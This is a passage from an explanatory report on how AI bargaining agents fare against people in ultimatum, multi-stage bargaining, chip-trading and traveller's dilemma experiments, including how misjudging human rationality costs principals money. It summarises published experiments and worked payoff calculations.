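Dollars may still overstate the loss for people who refuse the low offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder who gives being behind a weight of a = 0.5 values an offer of 40 at 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30, because it leaves them 20 dollars behind. Refusing the 10 gives them 0, so they are worse off by 30 rather than 40. For people who accept the low offer, dollars understate the loss. A responder with a = 0.1 values the offer of 40 at 38 and the offer of 10 at 2, so they lose 36, although they are just 30 dollars poorer. If all 65 who refuse the low offer had a weight of 0.5 and all 30 who accept it had a weight of 0.1, the average loss would be about 30 instead of 35. If the 65 had a weight of 1, it would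 be about 24.

How far to trust this correction depends on why people refuse. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) lists explanations economists have proposed, including fairness, reciprocity, anger, frustration and spite. In the paper's model, people refuse a positive offer only if they put some negative weight on the proposer's gain. Moral concern can raise the minimum offer such people will accept, but it can't produce a refusal by itself. On this account, responders get some of their satisfaction from costing the proposer money, which an assessor may not want to count as a benefit. Someone who refused in anger may also regret it the next day, in which case dollars are the better measure. Neither measure includes the insult of a stingy offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, for example, someone who refuses such an offer ends up exactly as well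 off as someone who never got one. It is simplest to report the loss in dollars and use that model to check how much smaller the loss could be.

### Six models and four sums of money

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models play the ultimatum game for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. In half of the set-ups the model made the offer on its own behalf, and in the other half a user asked it how much to propose. They told the models that the responder was either a person or another AI model, but no real responder took part. They ran each combination 50 times, and asked the models in separate prompts for the lowest share they would accept.

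Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder accepts offers of 25 percent or more and refuses anything less. A proposer can then earn at most 75 percent of the sum, and they calculated how much of that maximum each model gave up. The last two columns show the results for offers to people. Two cells are empty because the paper doesn't give separate figures for them.

| Model (release) | Average offer, all set-ups | Lowest share it would accept | Payoff given up, own behalf | Payoff given up, advising a user |
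|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 7.5% | 0.2% | 60% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 23.2% | 11.8% | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B (January 2025) | 33.1% | 16.5% | | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 44.1% | 10.0% | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B (December 2023) | 62.3% | 46.7% | 65% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (September 2024) | 67.9% | 36.3% | 77% | |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the rational benchmark, and came closer when advising a user than when playing for itself. Araujo and Uhlig's regressions imply that it offered people about 18 percent when playing for itself but recommended that users offer them less than 4 percent. A loss of 92 percent means that about nine in ten of its recommendations must have fallen below the 25 percent threshold. Gemma 3 did even worse. When it advised a user who faced a person, it recommended around 3 percent on average, and none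 of its recommendations reached the threshold.

In explaining one offer, GPT-5 mini wrote, "Since the responder is rational, they should accept any amount > 0," and concluded that offering 1 percent was best. This is the reasoning of the subgame-perfect equilibrium, and if the responder was a person, it clearly overestimates their rationality. But we can't tell from the paper whether the responder was a person or an AI model. Many of the models' explanations for low offers also mentioned that a sense of fairness could lead people to refuse, and Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason may not be what produced the offer.

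The size of the sum did not significantly change GPT-5 mini's offers. For every tenfold increase, Llama 3.2 cut its offer by about 13 percentage points, and Llama 3.3, Mistral and DeepSeek cut theirs by 5 to 9 points, while Gemma 3 raised its offer by about 6. Some reduction makes sense, because people reject offers less often when more money is at stake. But over the thousandfold range, even a cut of 5 points per tenfold increase adds up to 15 points, more than twice the whole effect that Oosterbeek and colleagues found among human proposers.

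### Replacing the fixed threshold

A threshold of 25 percent is a reasonable guess at the middle of the human range. It matches an envy weight of 0.5, and most responders refuse less than 25 percent, according to a teaching note from MobLab, a company that runs classroom experiments. But if only a slight majority refuse 24 percent, nearly half accept it, and Araujo and Uhlig's method still counts every such offer as a total loss.

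The next table compares their threshold with the invented acceptance curve from the earlier example, extended to more offers. The best offer is 40 under the curve, which earns 57, and 25 under the threshold, which earns 75.

| Offer | Share who accept (invented) | Proposer's average payoff | Given up, by the curve | Given up, by the 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15 | 74% | 100% |
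| 10 | 30% | 27 | 53% | 100% |
| 25 | 65% | 49 | 14% | 0% |
| 40 | 95% | 57 | 0% | 20% |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 12% | 33% |
| 60 | 100% | 40 | 30% | 47% |

The threshold exaggerates the cost of very low offers, since a few people accept them. It also exaggerates the cost of fair offers. By the threshold, an agent that made the best possible offer on this curve would appear to waste a fifth of its principal's money. This exaggeration accounts for most of DeepSeek's 31 percent in the earlier table. When DeepSeek advised users who faced people, it recommended a nearly even split, which would give up only about a tenth of the attainable payoff on the curve.

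GPT-5 mini's 92 percent would shrink to about 70 percent. The loss is still large, but its exact size depends on how many people accept 1 percent, and there is little human data on this because human proposers seldom offer so little. It probably also depends on the sum. One percent of 10 dollars is only a dime, but many people might hesitate to turn down 100 dollars, which is 1 percent of 10,000 dollars.

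The figures for AI responders show that with a sharp cutoff, a tiny difference in the offer can decide the whole payoff. For these responders, Araujo and Uhlig set the cutoff at the average minimum that the same model had demanded as a responder. GPT-5 mini's minimum was below 1 percent of the sum, but most of its offers were even smaller, so it gave up 96 percent of the attainable payoff when it advised users facing an AI model. On a sum of 10 dollars, offering a few cents more would have earned the user nearly the full amount instead of nothing.

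Their measure also assumes that the proposer wants as much money as possible, but the prompts didn't include that goal. A user who asks "How much should I propose and why?" might want a fair deal.

### Offers above half

Mistral and Llama 3.2 made the opposite mistake and offered more than half on average. Llama 3.3 did so only in some set-ups. It gave away more than 90 percent when it played for itself against another AI model, but it told users to offer an AI model only about 20 percent of a 10-dollar sum.

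Offering more than half barely raises the chance of acceptance. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, everyone already accepts an even split, so each extra dollar only moves money from the principal to the counterpart. On the invented curve, offering 60 instead of 40 costs the principal 17 dollars on average and gives the counterpart 22 more. Together they gain 5 dollars because the few people who would have refused 40 now accept. The counterpart profits from this mistake, whereas an offer of 10 hurts them both.

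Offering too much can be just as expensive for the principal as offering too little. An offer of 73 dollars out of 100 loses as much as an offer of 10. Llama 3.2, acting on its own behalf, offered people even more, about 82 percent. Even if everyone accepted, that would leave it 18 dollars out of 100, which is 39 less than the best offer earns. An assessor therefore can't tell from the share of payoff given up whether an agent offers too much or too little. By Araujo and Uhlig's measure, Llama 3.2 gave up 77 percent by offering people too much, and Gemma 3 gave up 80 percent by offering them too little.

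Some of the generous offers may come from underestimating how readily the other side will accept. Araujo and Uhlig found that many of the models' explanations treated rejection as the main danger. Mistral advised one user to keep 1 dollar out of 10 and give 9 to an AI model, to be sure of getting something. Araujo and Uhlig also suspect that developers have trained the models to be so helpful and polite that they give money away, but did not test this.

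The dictator game can separate these explanations. The proposer divides the money as before, but the other player can't refuse, so the risk of refusal can't affect the offer. Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both games. Five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. An expectation that people would refuse didn't cause those models' generosity, so a better acceptance curve might not change their offers much.

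### How much the instructions matter

In the ultimatum game, Polachek and colleagues gave the models the instructions from the Indian experiment, in which people had offered 19 percent on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) offered 2 percent, DeepSeek-R1 4 percent and Kimi K1.5 (January 2025) 6 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) and GPT-4 (2023) were close to the human average, at 20 and 23 percent. The other five offered more: GPT-3.5 Turbo 28 percent, GPT-4o 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 37, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 and GPT-5.1 45.

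The low offers are hard to interpret because the instructions encouraged them. Andersen and others wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so they told proposers that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that the smallest offer therefore earns the proposer the most. A model that offered one rupee may have just been following that hint. GPT-5.1's offer of 45 percent is more informative because it went against the hint. But the prompt also included an instruction to answer as a human would, which could have pushed offers up. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 came from the same developer three months apart, and the difference between 7.5 and 45 percent may be due as much to the prompts as to the models.

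DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was one rupee. Yet one reasoning trace that Polachek and colleagues published includes the observations that people often refuse low offers and that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 percent to avoid this. The model evidently had this information, even if its offers often didn't reflect it.

A model's willingness to accept low offers also doesn't show what it expects others to accept. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with human players. As a responder, GPT-4o accepted 1 dollar out of 100 in all 100 runs, as the rational benchmark prescribes. As proposers, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 did not differ significantly from people, while Qwen 2.5 offered significantly more. Corazzini and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 7B, which offered 46 to 48 percent but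 accepted almost any positive amount.

Telling a model who its counterparts are could help where acceptance differs between societies. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, gave GPT-3.5 written profiles of six small-scale societies and had it play as a member of each. Its offers and refusals varied between the societies and roughly matched the human data where such data existed. This match is too rough for setting an offer, because the difference between offering 30 and 40 percent can determine whether half of the counterparts refuse.

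## Bargaining over several rounds

In most real negotiations, the person who turns down an offer can make a counteroffer, so a refusal delays the deal instead of ending it. Suppose a shop turns down a supplier's price on Monday and the two agree on another price on Friday. They lose a few days of sales, but they can still share the rest of the gain.

A discount factor measures the loss from delay as the fraction of its value that a point keeps after each extra round. With a factor of 0.95, 100 points are worth 95 after one round of delay, and with a factor of 0.4 they are worth 40. The two sides can have different factors, for example because one of them has goods that spoil. The lower the factors, the closer a refusal comes to losing everything, as it does in the ultimatum game.

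### The equilibrium of a three-stage game

Fu and colleagues used a game that Ochs and Roth introduced in 1989. Two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. Player 1 makes the offer in the first and third stages, and Player 2 makes it in the second. If Player 2 refuses the last offer, both get nothing. The discount factor is 0.6 for Player 1 and 0.4 for Player 2, so delay hurts Player 2 more.

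The subgame-perfect equilibrium follows from working backwards.

1. In the third stage, Player 2 can only accept or get nothing. Player 1 offers 0 and keeps 100 points, which two rounds of delay have reduced to 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.
2. In the second stage, Player 1 accepts x points only if they are worth at least the 36 that waiting would bring. This requires 0.6x ≥ 36, so x ≥ 60. Player 2 offers 60 and keeps 40, which are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
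3. In the first stage, Player 2 accepts anything worth at least 16. Nothing has lost value yet, so Player 1 offers 16 and keeps 84.

Player 2 accepts at once. With d₁ and d₂ as the two discount factors, the same steps give an opening offer of

100 × d₂ × (1 − d₁)

If Player 1 lost less by waiting, with a factor of 0.9, the offer would fall from 16 to 4. If instead Player 2's factor were 0.8 rather than 0.4, the offer would rise from 16 to 32. So a low offer doesn't by itself show that an agent misjudges people. Its principal may lose less by waiting, which is an advantage against real people too. The agent would be misjudging people if it expected them to accept 16 merely because they can't earn more by refusing.

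### GPT-5.4 did not play the equilibrium

Fu and colleagues ran the game in March 2026 with 78 students in Osaka, 26 in each of three treatments. The students played ten rounds, with a random role and a new match each time, and were paid 40 yen per point for one randomly chosen round. In the first treatment they bargained with each other. In the second they bargained with GPT-5.4, which was given the rules of the game but no instructions on strategy. In the third they also bargained with GPT-5.4, but each student had a 50% chance of being paid what the model had earned in the same role against another student. Refusing the model's offer could therefore cost another student money.

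| | Person and person | Person and GPT-5.4 | Person and GPT-5.4, with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bargains | 130 | 260 | 260 |
| Agreement in stage 1 | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Agreement in stage 2 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 8.1% |
| Agreement in stage 3 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| No agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers | 88.5% | 86.2% | 97.7% |

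As Player 1 in the second treatment, GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 128 of 130 bargains. In the other two, it offered 64 and the equilibrium amount of 16. In the third treatment, it offered 40 in 125 of 130 bargains. Its offers were close to those people made to each other, not to the equilibrium. This is evidence against a general claim that language models bargain as if people were perfectly rational.

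The wording of the request mattered, though. When Fu and colleagues asked the same model 260 times for an opening offer and a reason, it offered 40 in 75 percent of its answers and 16 in 10 percent. In a typical explanation, the model calculated that a responder should prefer any offer of at least 17 to refusing, but offered 40 to make acceptance attractive. It evidently didn't expect people to accept the smallest amount that would leave them better off.

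The calculation in that explanation was wrong. The model calculated that a responder who refused could get at most the value of all 100 points in the third stage, which is 16 (0.4 × 0.4 × 100). But a responder can get more than that in the second stage. The model's answer matches the equilibrium only because, with these discount factors, 1 − 0.6 equals 0.4. An assessor who tested the agent on only this version of the game could mistake the error for correct backward reasoning.

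GPT-5.4 was no closer to the rational benchmark when it responded to offers. A rational responder would accept anything above 16 points, but in separate tests the model accepted 30 only 62 percent of the time. After refusing, it usually proposed 60 for Player 1 and 40 for itself. This is the equilibrium counteroffer, but by then the 40 points are worth only 16, so the model was asking for less than the 30 it had refused.

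People accepted the model's offers about as often as they accepted offers from each other, but acceptance rose from 86.2 to 97.7 percent when somebody else stood to gain. For an agent that keeps 60 points, that increase adds an average of about 7 points per bargain, before any later stages. Part of an agent's success can therefore come from people's concern for its principal, and an agent that ignored this concern would underestimate how many people will accept. It is uncertain how far the effect carries over to companies, because the beneficiary here was a fellow student and many participants reported that the payment rule had little influence on them.

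In the second treatment, students who moved first earned more against GPT-5.4 than against other people, averaging 56.3 points compared with 51.4. Most of this difference comes from failed talks between people, since first movers who reached an agreement with another person also earned about 56. Students who moved second earned slightly less against the model than against other people, with 36.7 points compared with 38.0. Both differences could arise without a wrong forecast. Player 1, whether a student or the model, had the stronger position because Player 1 moved first and had the higher discount factor.

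### The cost of one refusal

Suppose Player 1 offers 40 of the 100 points and Player 2 refuses. In the second treatment, people who refused the model's opening offer then offered the model 19.39 points on average. If Player 1 accepts that, it gets 0.6 × 19.39 = 11.6 points, and Player 2 gets 0.4 × 80.61 = 32.2. Together they get about 44 points instead of 100, with Player 1 losing about 48 and Player 2 about 8.

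Player 2 cannot gain money by refusing 40, because even if Player 1 accepted a counteroffer of 0, Player 2 would end up with 0.4 × 100 = 40. Fu and colleagues found that all 18 refusals of the model's offers were costly in this sense, compared with 11 of the 15 refusals between people. They treat the comparison with caution because the numbers are small. Caution is also needed because when nearly every offer is 40, nearly every refusal has to be costly.

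Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain all 18 refusals, since every participant had passed a quiz that included this kind of calculation. Fairness could explain them. In the inequality model used for single offers, if someone doesn't mind being ahead, an envy weight of about 0.4 is enough to make them prefer getting 32 points while the other side gets 12 to getting 40 while the other side gets 60.

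Hardly anyone in the experiment offered 16, the equilibrium offer, so there is no acceptance rate for it. An agent that offers 40 earns 53.3 points on average, with 86.2 percent of people accepting and the rest settling on 19.39. If those who refuse 16 also settle on 19.39, 58 percent of people would have to accept 16 for the agent to do equally well. That seems unlikely, given that most responders in the ultimatum game refuse 20 percent or less, even though refusing leaves them with nothing.

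If, for the sake of illustration, 30 percent accept 16, the costs of opening with 16 instead of 40 are as follows.

| | If a refusal ends the bargain | If the responder counters with 19.39 and the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Player 1 (the agent's principal) | 26 | 20 |
| Cost to Player 2 (the counterpart) | 30 | 12 |
| Cost to both together | 56 | 32 |

The chance to counter nearly halves the total loss, and it helps the counterpart more than the principal.

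The second column assumes that the agent gives up its forecast once somebody refuses. An agent that still expects equilibrium play won't accept 19.39 points, worth 11.6, because it expects to earn 36 in the last stage. It refuses and then offers next to nothing, which most people will probably refuse too. The extra rounds then save very little, and the loss is at least as large as in the first column. It is therefore worth assessing what an agent does after a refusal as well as what it offers first.

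### Aggressive offers among agents of the same kind

People lose even less by refusing a trade when they have many chances to trade. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and 1 dollar, so the group gained whenever a chip went to someone who valued it more. Each player proposed three trades, for nine turns in all, and the other two could accept or refuse.

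The researchers recruited 216 people to play the games, then repeated them with language models and with Bayesian agents. These agents are programs that assign probabilities to the other players' values, update those probabilities after each response and propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. They assume that others accept any trade that profits them, as a rational player would.

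The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. Yet groups of Bayesian agents earned the most, between 74 and 80 percent of the largest possible surplus. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o earned between 54 and 69 percent, depending on the number of colours, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro earned between 42 and 45 percent.

Each type of agent played only against its own kind, so this result doesn't show that expecting rational counterparts helps when that expectation is wrong. The Bayesian agents correctly assumed that their counterparts would accept every profitable trade. Their offers failed because they didn't know the others' values, and with each failed offer they lost one turn but learned something about those values.

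The aggressive terms can't explain the high group earnings either. When one player sells another four blue chips for green ones, the group gains four times the difference between their values for a blue chip. The number of green chips only determines how the two players split that gain. The Bayesian groups did well because they found profitable trades and accepted them.

People would probably turn down some of these offers. Their own proposals tended to exchange equal numbers of chips, and many said afterwards that they had aimed for fairness or mutual benefit. For example, a Bayesian agent might offer a person four blue chips in exchange for five green ones, which are worth $2.50 in total. If the person values each blue chip at 80 cents, the four are worth $3.20 to them, and they would gain 70 cents from the trade. If they refuse because five for four looks unfair, the agent infers that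 they value a blue chip at less than 62.5 cents and permanently rules out the true value of 80 cents.

The outcome then depends on the agent's own value for blue. If it is 30 cents, the agent will probably ask for fewer green chips, so the misreading gets the person a better deal. If it is 70 cents, the agent sees no price at which both could gain and stops offering blue, so both lose. Nobody has measured how often either would happen, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the Bayesian agents would earn more or less than people do when they trade with people.

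GPT-4o's results have the same limit for the opposite reason. In the games with three colours, its groups earned 62 percent of the possible surplus and the human groups earned 59 percent. But the models often gave away more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. The group total doesn't show these losses because, when copies of the same model trade with each other, one player's loss is another's gain. If the model bargained with a person, its principal would bear the loss and the person would keep the gain. Both language models date from May 2024.

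### Suppliers that take more of the surplus

In an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026), summarised by Fu and colleagues, people acting as retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. In most conditions the results resembled those of negotiations between people. The model suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus when the retailer carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, without free conversation.

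The retailers agreed to pay more, but overestimating people's rationality usually leads to refused offers and lost deals, so it is not the obvious cause here. The retailers may have had the weaker position, or they may have underestimated what unsold stock would cost them. The supplier would profit from that underestimate even if it made no forecast of how people behave. An assessor could distinguish between these explanations by giving the retailers a calculator that shows their expected profit under each contract. If the gap disappears, the retailers' miscalculations caused it.

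People can also lose out by trusting the agent's numbers. Shen and Jin (2024), also summarised by Fu and colleagues, found that consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds. This trust strengthens the agent's bargaining position whether or not its information is good.

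Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, show how much the division of surplus can depend on patience alone. They ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations with language models on both sides. The prompts stated each side's discount factor, a measure of its patience, and these factors accounted for 90 percent of the variation in surplus shares that the experimental design could explain. The shares also varied by developer. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

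No people took part, so misjudging people can't have caused these differences. The models also didn't play the equilibrium. They took 2.98 rounds on average instead of 1.25, and the delay used up between 21 and 34 percent of the achievable surplus. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, while the strongest never did.

As Liang and Xu point out, a firm can tell its agent to act more patiently than the firm is. In the three-stage game, an agent with a stated discount factor of 0.9 would offer 4 points instead of 16 and would hold out for 90 in the second stage instead of 60. Another agent that reads the number in its prompt may give way. A person may not know the number or care about it, and each refusal then reduces what a deal is worth to the firm at its true factor of 0.6. So an instruction that strengthens an agent against other agents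 could cause the same losses with people as a bad forecast.

### Whether people refuse AI offers more often

An agent that learned its acceptance curve from bargaining between people could overestimate or underestimate how likely people are to accept its offers, because the experiments have produced conflicting results on how people treat offers from AI.

In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025), people played 21 rounds of the ultimatum game. They refused offers that put them at a disadvantage more often, and felt worse about them, when the offers came from an AI rather than a person. When an offer favoured them, they were more likely to refuse it if it came from a person.

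In a much larger experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) asked people for the lowest offer they would accept. The average was only about 1 percent higher when ChatGPT made the offer on another participant's behalf (4.17) than when the participant made it (4.12). Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally did not treat algorithms and humans differently, but were more willing to give up money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

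Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) found the opposite of Borthakur and colleagues, using a game in which the other side kept 90 cents of a dollar and offered 10 (Whitehead, *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*). According to TechRound, 49.2 percent of people accepted when they thought the offer came from an AI, compared with 37.5 percent when they thought it came from a person. The researchers attribute the difference to people's belief that AI is rational, which leads them to decide more rationally.

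This result gives some support to an agent that expects rational behaviour, since the agent's presence seems to bring people closer to the benchmark. But it doesn't make the low offer a good one. With 49.2 percent of people accepting, a proposer who keeps 90 cents earns 44 cents on average. Offering 40 cents would earn more if at least 74 percent accepted.

The designs differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. People who get a single offer of 10 cents can't improve later offers by rejecting it, but over 21 rounds they may hope to. Repetition doesn't always lead people to reject more of an agent's offers, though. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, people accepted low offers from GPT-5.4 and from each other about equally often at first, but in the last five rounds they were more likely to accept them from the model. They also reported less anger at the model than people reported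 at each other. Because the evidence is mixed, an assessor needs separate acceptance curves for first and later meetings, taken from the agent's own negotiations.

The evidence on what people offer to an AI is more consistent. In Osaka, people offered less to GPT-5.4 than to each other, and in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, they offered 4.53 to ChatGPT and 4.81 to people. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of the AI label by presenting some players as AI when all of them were human. They had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points, where any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing.

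In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less per round. Human proposers who faced one opponent of each kind first offered 3.33 points to the one labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI were left out of agreements somewhat more often, but 71 percent of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements that included them.

This gap arose because the label itself weakened the labelled players' position, not because of a wrong forecast or weaker skill on their part. They were people like the others, played under the same rules, and didn't know how the screen presented them. A firm whose agent earned 18 percent less than a human negotiator might retrain the agent to forecast better and find that the gap remained.

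Telling the others that the AI acted for a person made little difference. The gap was 16.0 pence per round for AI described as independent and 14.8 pence for AI described as a delegate, although the data are also consistent with a somewhat larger effect. This fits the Osaka result, where a human beneficiary made people more willing to accept the model's offers but did not make them offer it significantly more. Telling people that an agent acts for someone may therefore help that person when the agent makes the offers, but help little when the agent receives them.

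## Joint plans that assume everyone plays the equilibrium

Someone who dislikes an agent's offer in a bargain can refuse it, but in joint work there may be no offer to refuse. The agent chooses a plan, or its own part in one, and the result depends on whether everyone's parts fit together. An agent that expects everyone to play an equilibrium can be wrong because someone makes a mistake, the equilibrium is bad for everyone and people don't play it, or there are several equilibria and people have a different one in mind.

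### Plans that a single slip can ruin

Suppose an agent is organising a product launch with five people. A tight plan is worth 100 but works only if all five do their part. A redundant plan is worth 80 and works if any three of them do. If each person complies with probability p, whatever the others do, the tight plan is worth 100 × p⁵ on average, and the redundant plan is worth

80 × [p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²]

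All five people gain from the launch, so the agent assumes that each will comply 99 percent of the time. At that rate the tight plan is worth 95 and the redundant plan 80, so the agent chooses the tight plan. If people actually comply 90 percent of the time, the tight plan is worth 59 and the redundant plan 79. A forecast error of 9 percentage points then leaves the group 20 worse off.

The more people a plan depends on, the more the same error matters.

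| People who must all comply | Chance of success if each complies 99% of the time | Chance of success if each complies 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% |

The two launch plans are equally good when people comply about 95.6 percent of the time. An agent that forecast 95 percent would choose the redundant plan and lose nothing by its error, while one that forecast 96 percent would choose the other plan and lose the full 20.

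The choice of plan also depends heavily on whether people make mistakes independently. If their mistakes come from a confusing instruction that everyone reads the same way, either all five comply or none do. The tight plan is then worth 90 and the redundant plan 72, so the agent was right to choose the tight one. An assessor who knows only the average compliance rate can't tell which plan is better.

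Paying people more to comply would help, but it could be expensive. In the quantal response model, the odds that someone complies are exp(λg), where g is what they gain by complying. Compliance of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, which requires a λg of 2.2. Compliance of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1, which requires a λg of 4.6. To raise compliance from 90 to 99 percent, a firm would have to slightly more than double what each person gains.

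Some joint plans are worth following only if people almost never slip. Suppose a self-driving car reaches a narrow bridge just before an oncoming driver. Once the car is on the bridge, the driver's best choice is to stop, so a car that assumes the driver will make that choice drives on. If going first saves 10 seconds worth 10 cents, and a collision costs 10,000 dollars, driving on pays only if the driver fails to stop less than about once in 100,000 times. At 99.9 percent compliance, the expected cost of a collision is 10 dollars, a hundred times the value of the time saved.

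An agent can also take a one-time mistake for a deliberate choice. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 (2023) play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 10. One of GPT-4's opponents was a program that refused to cooperate in the first round and cooperated in every round after that. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and never again. It earned 90 points and the program earned 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the first refusal and kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 and the program 82.

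The program kept cooperating however often GPT-4 refused to, which a person probably wouldn't do. If a person gave up after one more attempt, both players would end with 50 points, 22 fewer for GPT-4 and 32 fewer for the person than if GPT-4 had forgiven them. A better forecast can help an agent forgive people, and GPT-4 did start cooperating again when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. But a better forecast can also help an agent exploit people. When GPT-4 was told exactly what the program would do, it refused to cooperate in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points.

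### An equilibrium that is bad for both players

In the traveller's dilemma, an airline has broken identical antiques belonging to two passengers and doesn't know what they were worth. Each passenger separately claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both passengers that amount. Otherwise, the passenger with the lower claim gets that claim plus 2 dollars, and the other gets the lower claim minus 2 dollars. The economist Kaushik Basu devised the game in 1994, and Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* explains the logic. If the other passenger claims 100, a claim of 99 earns 101. If both see this and claim 99, each would do better with 98. The same reasoning continues down to 2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

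Suppose a person claims 97. The next table shows what happens for different claims by the agent.

| Agent's claim | Agent's principal gets | Person gets | Airline pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| 96 | 98 | 94 | 192 |
| 97 | 97 | 97 | 194 |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 194 |

The best reply is 96. If an agent expects equilibrium play and claims 2 instead, its principal and the person each lose 94 dollars, and the airline saves 188. Unlike a refused offer in the ultimatum game, this mistake doesn't destroy any money, so an assessor has to decide whether to count the airline's gain. If the two passengers were colleagues sharing a bonus pool, their employer would save the money.

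An agent loses much less if it expects the person to calculate less than they do. If it thought the person would claim 100, it would claim 99 and earn 95, which is 3 less than the best reply would have earned.

People usually claim far more than the equilibrium, which is the lowest claim allowed. Scientific American describes a laboratory experiment that Capra and others ran with economics students, and a web survey by Ariel Rubinstein without real payments. Becker, Carter and Naeve recruited members of the Game Theory Society, nearly all of them professional game theorists, for *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (2005). *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) reports a recent experiment at the Claremont Colleges in California.

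| Players | Claims allowed | Bonus and penalty | What people claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students | 80 to 200 cents | 5 cents | 180 on average |
| Economics students | 80 to 200 cents | 80 cents | 120 on average |
| About 2,500 web users | 180 to 300 dollars | 5 dollars | 55% claimed 300, fewer than 1 in 7 claimed 180 |
| 51 game theorists | 2 to 100 dollars | 2 dollars | Of the 45 who chose one number, 33 claimed 95 or more and 3 claimed 2 |
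| 108 people in California | 4 to 8 units | 1 unit | 5.94 on average, 26% claimed 4 |

The size of the bonus doesn't change the equilibrium in any of these experiments, but it seems to change what people do. With a bonus worth 4 percent of the range of claims, the students' average claim was 83 percent of the way from the lowest allowed claim to the highest. With a bonus worth 25 percent, the Californians' average was 49 percent of the way up. With a bonus worth 67 percent, the students' average was only 33 percent of the way up. One reason is that a larger bonus makes undercutting more tempting. If the other passenger claims 100 dollars, claiming 99 instead of 100 gains the bonus minus 1 dollar, which is 1 dollar when the bonus is 2 and 19 dollars when it is 20.

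The loss from expecting the equilibrium also shrinks when the bonus is larger. If all the students had claimed exactly the average, then with the small bonus an agent claiming 80 cents would have earned 54 percent less than the best reply, and with the large bonus 20 percent less.

Experience doesn't reliably make the equilibrium forecast more accurate. When Capra and others repeated the game, claims fell towards 80 with a large bonus but rose towards 200 with a small one. In California, 37 percent of people who moved first chose the equilibrium, compared with 15 percent of those who moved second, even though nobody could see the other player's claim. An agent that learned from one group could mispredict the other.

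The game theorists are the best evidence that people can understand the game and still make high claims. Becker and colleagues also asked them what they expected of their opponents, and very few expected the equilibrium. Some of the high claims may reflect generosity, since 10 of the 45 claimed 100, which never earns more than claiming 99 would and sometimes earns less. But most of the others had a selfish reason to claim a high amount if they thought their colleagues would.

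An agent that only gives advice can cause the same loss. Against those 45 game theorists, a user who followed advice to claim 2 would have earned at most 4 dollars from each. A claim of 94 would have earned 96 dollars from each of the 33 who claimed 95 or more. Even if it had earned nothing from the other 12, it would have averaged at least 70 dollars. Many users would probably ignore the advice to claim 2 once they saw the number, and then it would do no harm. But in a less transparent problem, such as what to bid for a contract, they may not notice that the advice is bad.

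In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, so they may also claim less against an AI. The best reply would then be lower too, but a claim of 2 would make sense only if the agent expected a claim of 2 or 3.

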